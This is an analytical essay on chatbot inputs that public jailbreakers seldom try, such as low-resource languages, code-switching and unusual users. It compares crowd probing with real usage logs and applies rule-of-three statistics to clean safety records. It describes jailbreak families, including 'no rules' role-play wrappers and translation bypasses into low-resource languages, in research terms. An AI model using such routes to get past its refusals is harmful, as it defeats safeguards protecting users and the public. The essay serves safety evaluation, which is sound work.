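# Long-tail inputs that public chatbot users seldom try

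## What counts as a long-tail input?

A chatbot is a program that replies to whatever a person types. Behind it sits a large language model, software that learned to produce text from a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. The companies that release chatbots also train them to decline certain requests, and as soon as a new one appears, members of the public set about getting it to do what it should decline. They try some kinds of input thousands of times and other kinds hardly at all. A long-tail input is an input of a kind that these people seldom or never try. (Statisticians speak of a long tail when a few kinds of thing account for most occurrences and a great many other kinds turn up now and then.)

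A long-tail input can be an ordinary message, such as a parent asking in Burmese how much paracetamol a toddler can have. That question falls in the long tail because of who tests chatbots and what they think to test.

### Crowd probing

Crowd probing means many members of the public testing a released chatbot, unpaid and uncoordinated, and sharing the failures they find. It became a popular pastime when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were doing it that winter. Almost anyone can try it because a chatbot accepts plain language, whereas getting round the manufacturer's controls on a phone takes specialist knowledge. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun, with some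 concern about the harm chatbots might do.

People mostly posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of "jailbreaks", cases where the user had got around a chatbot's restrictions. Failures became public within hours of each big company's release. A few prolific people collected the best examples, and the developers came to use these collections.

Anyone can take part, but not everyone does. Inie and colleagues found their interviewees by approaching the people most active in online discussions and asking them for more names, which would miss a prober who posts in Swahili on Facebook. Most of the 28 were men; the researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not, and four agreed to talk. The interviews therefore cover one prominent circle over one winter. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is larger and more recent. The researchers used a language model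 to sift 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000 about harms from AI. That count is too high, since two researchers who checked a sample of the selected posts agreed with about 70% of the model's choices. The posts cover complaints of every sort, not just deliberate probing, and the researchers warn that Reddit over-represents younger, male, American and highly educated users.

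People also find failures without looking for them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users of many kinds of software notice that something is wrong, compare notes and test their guesses together. In one case it cites, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Crowd probing is worth taking seriously as a test because, as in this case, users bring circumstances that no developer thought of.

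They also show that a failure becomes public only if somebody encounters it, recognizes it as a failure and tells people who pass it on. Somebody reading the caption, for example, has to know a mosque from a church. The survey evidence in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) is consistent with this, as users were more alert to failures they experience directly than to ones rooted in how developers build and release a system.

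### Why a clean record reassures people

If a chatbot has been public for two months, and many people have attacked it but nobody has posted anything terrible, it's natural to conclude that there is little or nothing terrible to find.

Developers and outside reviewers reason like this. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from their use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company described failures that its pre-release tests had missed and that emerged when staff used a model internally, and it cited the episode as support for the policy. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added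 that it would have been less confident had the model not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of Anthropic's own confidence came from the new model's similarity to earlier ones that had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour.

The inference is reasonable, and METR used it where it is fairly strong, since a catastrophe would come to public notice whatever language it started in. A wrong dose given in Burmese very likely wouldn't, because only the person who asked would see it, and that person may not know it was wrong. A lack of public reports is therefore poor evidence about small, private harms.

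How much an absence of bad news counts also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that a company post on safety leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, an absence of bad news would count for a lot, and it would matter greatly which inputs the news covers.

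### Safeguards, refusals and the harmful response rate

Probers test a chatbot's safeguards. One safeguard is refusal, which developers train into the model so that it declines to help with, say, building a bomb. The rest are separate filters around the model. For example, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that its generally released models come with classifiers that run over the inputs. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here roughly acceptable and unacceptable.

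Researchers measure how well safeguards hold by sending a chatbot requests it should refuse and calculating the share that get a harmful answer. This share is the harmful response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sorted every reply by hand as safe, harmful, or unrelated and invalid. Only harmful replies raise the jailbreak rate, so a chatbot that answers in gibberish does as well as one that politely declines. A low rate in a language the model barely knows may therefore reflect incompetence rather than caution. The samples can also be small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the prompts that were still sound after machine translation, which left 47 for the single-question tests, so each answer moves the rate by about two percentage points.

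A harmful response rate also leaves out the opposite error, over-refusal, or declining a harmless request. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) measured both errors in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*. In each of the EU's 24 official languages, they sent models 100 harmful prompts and 100 that only looked harmful, then counted how many harmful prompts the models accepted and how many harmless ones they rejected.

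### Three senses of "rare"

An input can be rare in different senses. It may be rare among the crowd's attempts, so the public record has little or nothing on it. It may be rare in real use, meaning among all the messages that users actually send (the real input distribution), so a failure reaches few people. Or it may be rare in training data, so the model had little to learn from. People can easily confuse these senses, for instance by assuming that hardly anyone types the inputs the crowd never tried.

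A language can be rare in training data and still have many users. The web holds little Burmese text, yet *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) includes Burmese in a chart limited to languages with at least one million active users. Burmese is probably also rare among the inputs tried by people who publicly probe chatbots, judging by who those people are. It may still make up a tiny share of all messages, and both the number of users and the share of messages matter.

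In the best-known family of jailbreaks, the user tells the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. Probers have posted a great many versions, so these prompts are among the most common they try, but someone who wants help with a cover letter never types one. The prompts may not be rare in training data either, since they are posted on the open web, where developers collect text.

A made-up nonsense string, forty random characters that nobody has typed before, is rare in all three senses. Its failures would hurt almost no one by accident. (An attacker who searched for such strings automatically would be another matter.)

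Nearly every message longer than a few words is unique, so almost every individual message is rare. Rarity therefore has to be judged by kinds of input, and someone has to decide how broad each kind is. Probers do sometimes try random characters, even if they never try a particular string. "Questions in Burmese" might look tested because a few people asked about the weather, even though nobody has asked a medical question in Burmese. Anyone who claims that users have or haven't covered a kind of input should define that kind.

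### Low-resource languages

Language is where the tail is easiest to measure. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, and several studies define "little" by Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Kanepajs and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Marx and Dunaiski use the same lower line for the four African languages in their study:

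| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Roughly one part in |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 10,500 |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 0.0095% | 10,500 |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 91,000 |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 143,000 |

All four are far below the threshold, Afrikaans and Kiswahili by a factor of ten and isiXhosa by more than a hundred, so "low-resource" covers a very wide range. Kanepajs and colleagues classify over 90% of the world's 7,000 or more languages as low-resource, with 1.2 billion speakers in total.

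The threshold is useful because anyone can check it. Without one, researchers apply the label "low-resourced" too loosely. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, found it applied to Bengali, which has 228 million speakers, and even to Chinese. But a language's share of web text is a proxy for several things, and it measures some of them badly.

Languages labelled "low-resource" can have very different numbers of speakers. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on these languages and compared pairs that an existing classification groups together by how much data is available. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000. isiZulu has about six times as many speakers as Konkani, a language of India. A safety failure in one language of a pair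 would therefore reach far more people than a failure in the other.

Counting text by language can also hide dialects. All Arabic goes into one total, for example, and a large total can include a regional variety with almost no written text. Where a language has no standard spelling, the little text that exists contains fewer examples of each form than its size suggests, because the same word is spelled in several ways.

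A web archive holds writing, so it can underrepresent languages that are mostly spoken. Nigatu and colleagues quote researchers on Indigenous languages who point out that the speech that communities most value often comes from elders, the people least likely to be online. But many of these communities now use English or Spanish for technology and chatting. People who speak a language at home may not type it to a chatbot, in which case a count of speakers would overstate its use there.

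The share is a rough guide even to how well software handles a language. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have identical shares, but when Marx and Dunaiski ran their prompts through Google Translate and back into English, the Afrikaans versions were noticeably closer to the originals (0.67 against 0.52 on BLEU, a score for overlapping wording). Afrikaans probably benefits from its close relation to Dutch. Shares also change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for "low-resourced", a state that a language can leave, over "low-resource", which sounds permanent, and gives Arabic as its example of a language that has left that state.

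### Four kinds of long-tail input

Language is only one way for a message to fall outside what the crowd tries.

- **Language.** A parent asks in Burmese how much paracetamol a toddler can have.
- **Form of language.** A trader in Nairobi asks about a loan in a mixture of Kiswahili and English, with text-message spelling. Mixing languages or dialects within a message is called code-switching.
- **Subject and circumstance.** A tenant in a small island state asks, in perfectly standard English, how much notice a landlord has to give there.
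- **User.** A widower of eighty, new to computers, asks about his pension and takes the reply for an official decision.

The widower is an odd case because his words might be identical to a prober's. His input is long-tail because the probers haven't been in his situation. He may act on a confident wrong answer about pensions that a prober would laugh at and post. The four kinds of long-tail input can overlap, and a question about local land law from an elderly Burmese speaker using dialect belongs to all of them.

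### Ordinary use and adversarial use

A weakness in the tail can do harm by two routes, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

In ordinary use, someone asks a normal question in good faith and gets a wrong answer, an unsafe one, a refusal or nonsense. The review *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) focuses on these users and cites a survey in which 10% of users reported that following ChatGPT's guidance had caused them harm. In adversarial use, someone wants the harmful answer and deliberately tries long-tail inputs because the safeguards may be weaker there. The standard example is the translation bypass, in which someone takes a request that the chatbot refuses in English and puts it into another language, though Marx and Dunaiski found that translation alone mostly no longer works. The two kinds of use differ in intent, which is also how *STAR* (2024) distinguishes red teaming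 (deliberate testing for bad behaviour) from innocuous use. Crowd probers fall between the two because they use an attacker's methods, mostly without an attacker's purpose.

How often an input occurs also matters differently for ordinary users and attackers. For ordinary users, the number of people harmed depends on it. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 is of some neglected kind. That is 10,000 messages a day, and if one answer in fifty does harm, 200 people are harmed daily, possibly without any of them posting a screenshot. An attacker needs only one input that works and can send it as often as he likes, so an input that no honest user ever types, like the nonsense string, can still matter a lot.

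An average safety score can hide poor results in individual languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) re-examines published harmlessness scores for several early chatbots in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. That average is no use to an attacker, who would choose Bengali, or to a Bengali speaker with an ordinary question, who has no such choice of language.

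## How far do the crowd's prompts differ from what people really ask?

Nobody publishes a full count of probing attempts. The companies that run chatbots keep most messages private, and it is rarely clear from a message why somebody sent it. Probers post the attempts that worked and leave out the rest. Any comparison between what the crowd tries and what everybody types therefore relies on indirect evidence: open conversation logs, shared collections of jailbreak prompts, and interviews with probers.

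### Open logs

The two best-known logs come from free websites that academics set up in 2023. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from a site where visitors could talk to 25 models between April and August of that year. Visitors could chat with one model or, in a format called Chatbot Arena, put the same question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. They didn't need to register, and the team kept them interested by making a game of it and regularly publishing a leaderboard.

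People often go to a site like that to see what the models can do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the users as being there to evaluate models, and reports that their conversations are shorter than those in other logs, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

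Visitors also tried different things with different models. Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for sexual, violent, hateful and similar text, and counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote. By that measure, attempts made up 3% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, which refused nearly all such requests, and 5% of those with GPT-4. The figure was 23% for Vicuna-33B, an open model with little safety training, and most of those conversations were sexual. Presumably users told one another which model would write erotica. The measure is crude because it counts a novelist's murder scene and misses a polite request for something dangerous.

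The other log is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected conversations from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations. The release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and contains just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. A larger release followed. The service attracted people who were familiar with Hugging Face, wanted a model they would otherwise have had to pay for or couldn't get, and didn't mind strangers reading what they typed.

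Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, the moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual, so a log can contain many rule-breaking messages even if few users were testing the chatbot.

Smaller or later collections include 140,000 Arena conversations from 2025, in which users voted between two answers, and ShareGPT, a site where people posted their own ChatGPT conversations. ShareGPT encouraged people to share their "wildest" conversations, so the collection contains what they thought would amuse others.

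### Shared jailbreak prompts

Prompts that people post as jailbreaks are the most direct evidence of probing. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 shared prompts of all kinds from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the posters' own tags. Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

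The search covered the Reddit communities with the most posts mentioning "ChatGPT" and the 20 largest Discord servers that came up for the same word. That is a sensible way to find the busiest places where people trade jailbreaks, but it would miss a complaint about a bad medical answer, which nobody would tag as a jailbreak.

The sites also filter the prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the website JailbreakChat vetted each prompt that users uploaded, let members vote on whether it worked, and put the most popular at the top. Visitors saw the prompts that had worked, but not how many others had failed. These prompts were also general-purpose wrappers, to which each user added their own request, so we can learn little from them about the subjects or languages of those requests.

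Sharing also leads people to try the same prompts repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total, from at most 1,297 users, so these thousands of attempts tested only about seven different wrappers.

### People who probe

The 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues conducted in the winter of ChatGPT's release give the fullest picture of the probers themselves. Eight of the interviewees held doctorates. The researchers stopped when further interviews were turning up little that was new. That is a good reason to stop when listing people's methods and motives, but it gives no estimate of how common each one is.

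A survey can reach people who never post anything. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women out of roughly 900 respondents reported having jailbroken a chatbot. Women made up 42% of the sample but 26% of the jailbreakers. The jailbreakers were also somewhat younger and rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly. The skew towards young, confident men therefore extends beyond enthusiasts, though it is milder.

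The respondents gave three reasons about equally often: to explore the chatbot's limits, to be entertained, and to get information that it had refused to give. The third reason can apply to ordinary users as well as probers. Someone whose harmless question about medication is refused, and who rewords it until it works, might well report this as jailbreaking. If many of the respondents were like that, the crowd is broader than the forums suggest and tries more ordinary subjects. Few of those attempts would reach a public collection, however, because the person got the answer and moved on.

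### The languages people type

Language is easier to count than motive, so it allows the cleanest comparison. Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of turns in each language for several collections, a turn being one user message together with the reply:

| Log | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
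| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

Among these three collections, the ones that depend more on people showing off or comparing models contain a higher share of English. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. WildChat, where 53% of turns are in English, looks like a reasonable match.

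The match doesn't extend past English. Chinese and Russian together make up a quarter of WildChat's turns and more than half of its non-English turns. On ChatGPT, the most common languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but Spanish makes up less than 3% of WildChat.

Much of the gap probably comes from where people could get ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia while WildChat was running. WildChat's free chatbot needed no account, and 30% of its users had internet addresses in those three places, where the model was otherwise hard to use. ChatGPT's figures also leave out the many Chinese and Russian speakers who use other companies' chatbots. What people ask differs from one chatbot to another, so a log that represents one service well may represent another poorly.

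Another reason is that the WildChat release behind these percentages ends in May 2024, while OpenAI's figures run to June 2026. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of ChatGPT's users since July 2023, among languages with at least a million active users. The WildChat release misses any of that growth that came after May 2024.

The units also differ, so even the agreement on English is weaker than it looks. WildChat's figure counts turns, so a person who sends 500 messages counts 500 times. OpenAI counts people and assigns each one the language they use most. A nurse in Yangon who sends six messages in English for every four in Burmese would be an English user in OpenAI's figures, and her Burmese messages, which might be the ones about her children, would not be counted. If English speakers write more or less than everyone else, English's share of messages could be quite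 different from its share of users.

Language counts need similar care. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues report 65 in the same log. Zhao's team used a different language detector and, at least for WildChat, counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts. By that rule WildChat has 68 languages, but a language can be counted with only 101 prompts out of more than 2.6 million turns. Even if a tenth of those 101 prompts were about health, very likely none of the ten would ask about a toddler's dose of paracetamol.

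### The subjects people ask about

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from inside OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper written partly by OpenAI staff, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic, so that no person read the messages.

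"How People Use ChatGPT" found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Tutoring or teaching alone made up 10%, computer programming 4.2%, and games and role play 0.4%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues grouped a sample of English prompts into 20 clusters and found that coding and software were the main subject. They cautioned that the proportions might not match real life because some clusters held near-identical prompts, probably sent by scripts.

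The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable because each team drew up its own categories. Zhao and colleagues estimated from a sample of 1,000 English conversations that coding made up 6.7% of WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), using a later release and a different classifier, found about twice that.

Hicke and Tomlinson got round the problem by applying the same classifier to two logs. One was WildChat's larger release of 4.8 million conversations, from which they used only the part before September 2024. The other was a sample of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot through its English interface between April and September 2024. They divided the people in each log by how many days they had been active. These are the shares of conversations among the least active group, on one to ten days:

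| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's casual visitors wrote roughly six times as much fiction and verse and asked about travel a fifth as often. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the overall mix of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and rises as they diverge. WildChat was closest to Copilot's most active users, with a divergence of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the least active. They concluded that WildChat over-represents "power users", probably because of where its creators hosted it. WildChat also contains a lot of automated traffic, in which a program repeatedly sends the same template.

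Copilot is an unusual comparison because it is part of a search engine. At the start of the period, 62% of its tasks were simple factual lookups and 5% were attempts to find a website, so part of the difference comes from the product. Still, people who use a chatbot twice a month to plan a holiday are common, and WildChat includes few of them.

People may also hold back when they know researchers will publish what they type. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided this by asking 300 people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories, which European data law entitles individuals to request. The donated histories contained 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common subject, at 10%, followed closely by finance. Conversations averaged six turns, compared with 2.6 among the most committed WildChat users. Nearly 95% of WildChat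 users had only one conversation there.

The donors were not representative either. Karnam and colleagues required them to have at least 100 past conversations and recruited only in the United States and four European countries. Only four donors were 65 or over, so older people are almost as rare in this sample as they are on the forums.

### Who the users are now

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of its active users had typically masculine first names, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Inie and colleagues did their interviews in the same period, and 24 of their 28 subjects were men. The people probing chatbots that winter didn't look very different from other users, at least in their sex ratio.

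The users have changed a great deal since. By June 2025 the masculine share had fallen to 48%, and use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries. So a chatbot's public record can start out fairly representative of its users and become less so, even if the crowd keeps probing as before. As in the early crowd, many users were young, and people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults in the study.

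The figures on ordinary use also need correcting, because Chatterji and colleagues left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of sharing their data, users under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. Determined jailbreakers are more likely than most users to have been banned or to work logged out, so the sample makes everyday use look cleaner than it is and exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

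### Telling one log from another

Two logs could match on topic and language, which are categories chosen in advance, and still differ in other ways. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested for such differences by checking whether a program could identify which collection a conversation came from. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, including two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the later Arena data and ShareGPT. They deleted identifying marks, such as the placeholders one team used for names, and hid the chatbot's replies so that only the user's words remained. Then they trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal representation of those words.

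The classifier identified the right source 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. It distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M from the newer Arena data 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though both come from the same platform.

To see whether topic explained this, Suh and Chang picked subsets of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT that matched on subject, what the user wanted done, how later messages followed from earlier ones, and length. Accuracy at telling pairs of logs apart fell by only three to six points, to between 75% and 83%. People phrase requests differently from one collection to the next in ways that the usual categories miss. A log could have the same proportion of health questions as real use, even if those questions are unlike the ones that patients ask.

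The result doesn't show that the prompts differ in ways that matter for safety, because a classifier can achieve high accuracy from small habits of style. Suh and Chang also can't tell which collection is closest to real use, or separate the effect of recruitment from the effects of payment and date. The two Arena logs, for example, are about two years apart. All seven samples are in English, so the study doesn't cover the languages where the tail is longest.

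The differences carry over to models trained on the logs. Some researchers train models to imitate users, mainly to test chatbots without recruiting people. Suh and Chang trained one such simulated user on each collection, gave them all the same goals, and had them talk to the same chatbot. A classifier trained only on real conversations could still identify which of two collections a simulated user had been trained on, with 59% to 75% accuracy (chance is 50%). A simulated user trained on WildChat imitates WildChat's visitors, so many of the prompts they leave out are presumably missing from its output too.

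### What the stand-ins can show about probers

The logs seem to record plenty of ordinary use, and the contrast between crowd and public is probably overdrawn. Only about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M had any flagged content. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots refused less than 3% of the time in either log. I would expect a higher rate if most visitors were attacking them, although some of the models seldom refused anything. Even data from events held to probe chatbots contains many everyday questions. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) draws on public red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023 and 2024. The researchers read a sample of conversations from those events and from ShareGPT, and most weren't jailbreak attempts. People were asking general-knowledge questions or seeing what the system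 could do, perhaps as a warm-up.

WildChat also covers a wide range of prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on each of several collections and tested how well it predicted the prompts in the others. Apart from models trained on the collection being tested, the WildChat model did best on two of them. OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to check their topic classifiers, which is a fair use because a classifier needs varied examples more than it needs them in the right proportions.

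This makes the logs better evidence about people in general but worse evidence about probers. If most visitors to a model-comparison site wanted help with Python, the languages and subjects in its logs mainly reflect programmers who like trying new models. Probers are an unknown fraction of these visitors, and nobody can pick them out reliably, because a flagged message may come from someone writing erotica and an unflagged one from a careful tester.

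The evidence supports a narrower finding, that people who volunteer for free public chatbots, post jailbreaks or give interviews about them tend to be technically confident. Several imperfect sources agree on this, so it is fairly believable. These people are also mostly male in the sources that record their backgrounds. Their English-language traffic leans towards code and fiction, and the mix of languages in the logs depends on who happened to have access. How much this skew should change an estimate of risk is a statistical question.

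None of the sources can show that the crowd never tried a given input. The jailbreak collections contain only successful attempts, so a Burmese question about paracetamol would be missing whether nobody had tried it or a thousand people had tried it and received good answers. The logs include both failed and successful attempts, but they cover only a few websites, mostly between 2023 and 2025, and models that people have largely stopped using.

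## What do many failed attempts say about inputs nobody tried?

Suppose members of the public try a million times to get a harmful answer out of a new chatbot, and nobody succeeds. The implications for other users depend on how those attempts are spread across kinds of input, compared with how ordinary messages are spread.

### The same failures, averaged two ways

Divide all inputs into strata, so that every input belongs to exactly one. Stratum i has three numbers attached to it. Its real-use weight wᵢ is its share of all the messages users send, its crowd weight qᵢ is its share of the probes, and its failure rate pᵢ is the chance that an input in it gets a harmful answer. The failure rates for the public and the crowd are then:

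- public failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …
- crowd failure rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

The p's are the same in both lines, assuming for now that a prober's message and an ordinary one in the same stratum are equally likely to fail. Only the weights differ. Here is an invented chatbot with three strata:

| Stratum | Real-use weight (w) | Crowd weight (q) | Failure rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
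| English | 50% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Other widely written languages | 45% | 9.9% | 0.02% |
| Low-resource languages | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |

The crowd of probers finds about 1.2 failures in every 10,000 probes, while the public encounters 6.4 in every 10,000 messages. Low-resource languages account for 78% of the public's failures but 8% of the crowd's, so even a prober who finds a failure in one of these languages will probably see it as an oddity.

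The two rates agree if the crowd's weights match the public's, or if the chatbot fails equally often in every stratum. They differ when failure rates vary across strata and the crowd's attention varies with them. The crowd's experience understates the failure rate if the crowd neglects the weak strata, as in the table, and overstates it if the crowd concentrates on them. Jailbreak screenshots, for example, probably make a chatbot look worse than it is for someone who wants a recipe.

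Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for any given input does not. *JAWS* (2022) describes the usual correction, which is to weight each observation by how much more common its kind is in the population of interest than in the sample, here w divided by q. That would correct the crowd's figure in the table. It can't change a clean record, because every observation is zero and stays zero after reweighting. It also can't help with a stratum that has no probes.

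Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine the results of tests that found no failures with information about which inputs the program will receive and prior beliefs about its reliability. After such tests, the useful question is how high the failure rate could be without anyone having noticed.

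### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent (knowing one result doesn't help predict another), the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After n trials with no failures, 3/n is approximately a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good when n is above about 30. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

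Drug safety researchers rely heavily on this rule. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the upper bound on the reaction's rate is 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns them not to conclude from zero events that a drug doesn't cause a particular effect. It tells them to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for the effect.

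If probers recognize and report only one in ten of a chatbot's harmful answers, 100 probes with no reported harm provide about as much evidence as ten would if every harmful answer were reported. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is then ten times higher. Probers are probably least likely to recognize and report small, private harms, such as a wrong drug dose in Burmese.

The rule also needs a value for n, but nobody counts the crowd's unsuccessful attempts. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily once a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and favors applying the rule of three to the patients studied in trials. The article adds that the rule works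 for subgroups, such as one sex or age band, using the subgroup's own numbers.

### A million clean probes, and a hundred of them

We can apply the rule to the chatbot with a million clean probes. The probe counts here are invented, but the traffic figure comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who report that ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025.

Pooling the million probes gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million messages. At 18 billion messages a week, that is up to 54,000 failures.

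Suppose that only 100 of the million probes were in a dozen neglected languages, and that those languages make up 1% of real messages, or 180 million a week. Even if none of the million probes found a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in those languages comes from the 100 probes alone. That bound is 3%, which would allow up to 5.4 million failures a week.

The result depends almost entirely on how many of the million fell in the stratum:

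| Clean probes in the stratum | Upper bound on its failure rate | Weekly failures that fit the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 54,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 540,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 5.4 million |
| 10 | 26% | 47 million |
| 0 | none | 180 million |

(The shortcut is too rough for ten probes, so that row uses the exact formula.) In the top row, the stratum gets 1% of the probes, the same as its share of messages, so its figure equals the pooled one. In the row with 100 probes, the stratum's share of messages is 100 times its share of probes, so its figure is 100 times the pooled one. The multiplier is always w divided by q, until q is so small that the bound reaches 100%.

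The worst-case results for fifty neglected strata can't be added together. When three failures are expected, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a clean record is consistent with up to about three expected failures among all the probes. Spreading those three evenly over the million probes gives the pooled bound, while putting them all among the hundred probes in neglected languages gives a bound of 3% for those languages. All the strata share the same three expected failures, so the worst-case failure rate for the whole service is the pooled bound multiplied by the largest w/q of any stratum.

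The 5.4 million is an upper bound, not an estimate. One way to get an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). After 100 probes without a failure, that is about 1%, or 1.8 million failures a week. With no probes, it is one half. The rule assumes that, before any testing, every failure rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, which is much too pessimistic for a product trained to behave well.

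A more sensible starting point would take into account the results of the English probes. If the same safeguard works in every language, the lack of failures in English is good evidence about the neglected languages, and their true failure rate is close to the pooled figure. If the safeguard depends on English wording, the English results are little evidence about the other languages. Deciding between these cases requires knowing how safeguards work inside the model, which the statistics can't show.

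### Probes have to resemble the messages

The 3% bound assumes that the hundred probes are a fair sample of the messages people send in those languages. Asking for bomb recipes in Burmese doesn't test the medical advice a chatbot gives in Burmese. If a tenth of the stratum's messages are about health and none of the hundred probes were, the probes put no limit on the failures among those 18 million health messages a week.

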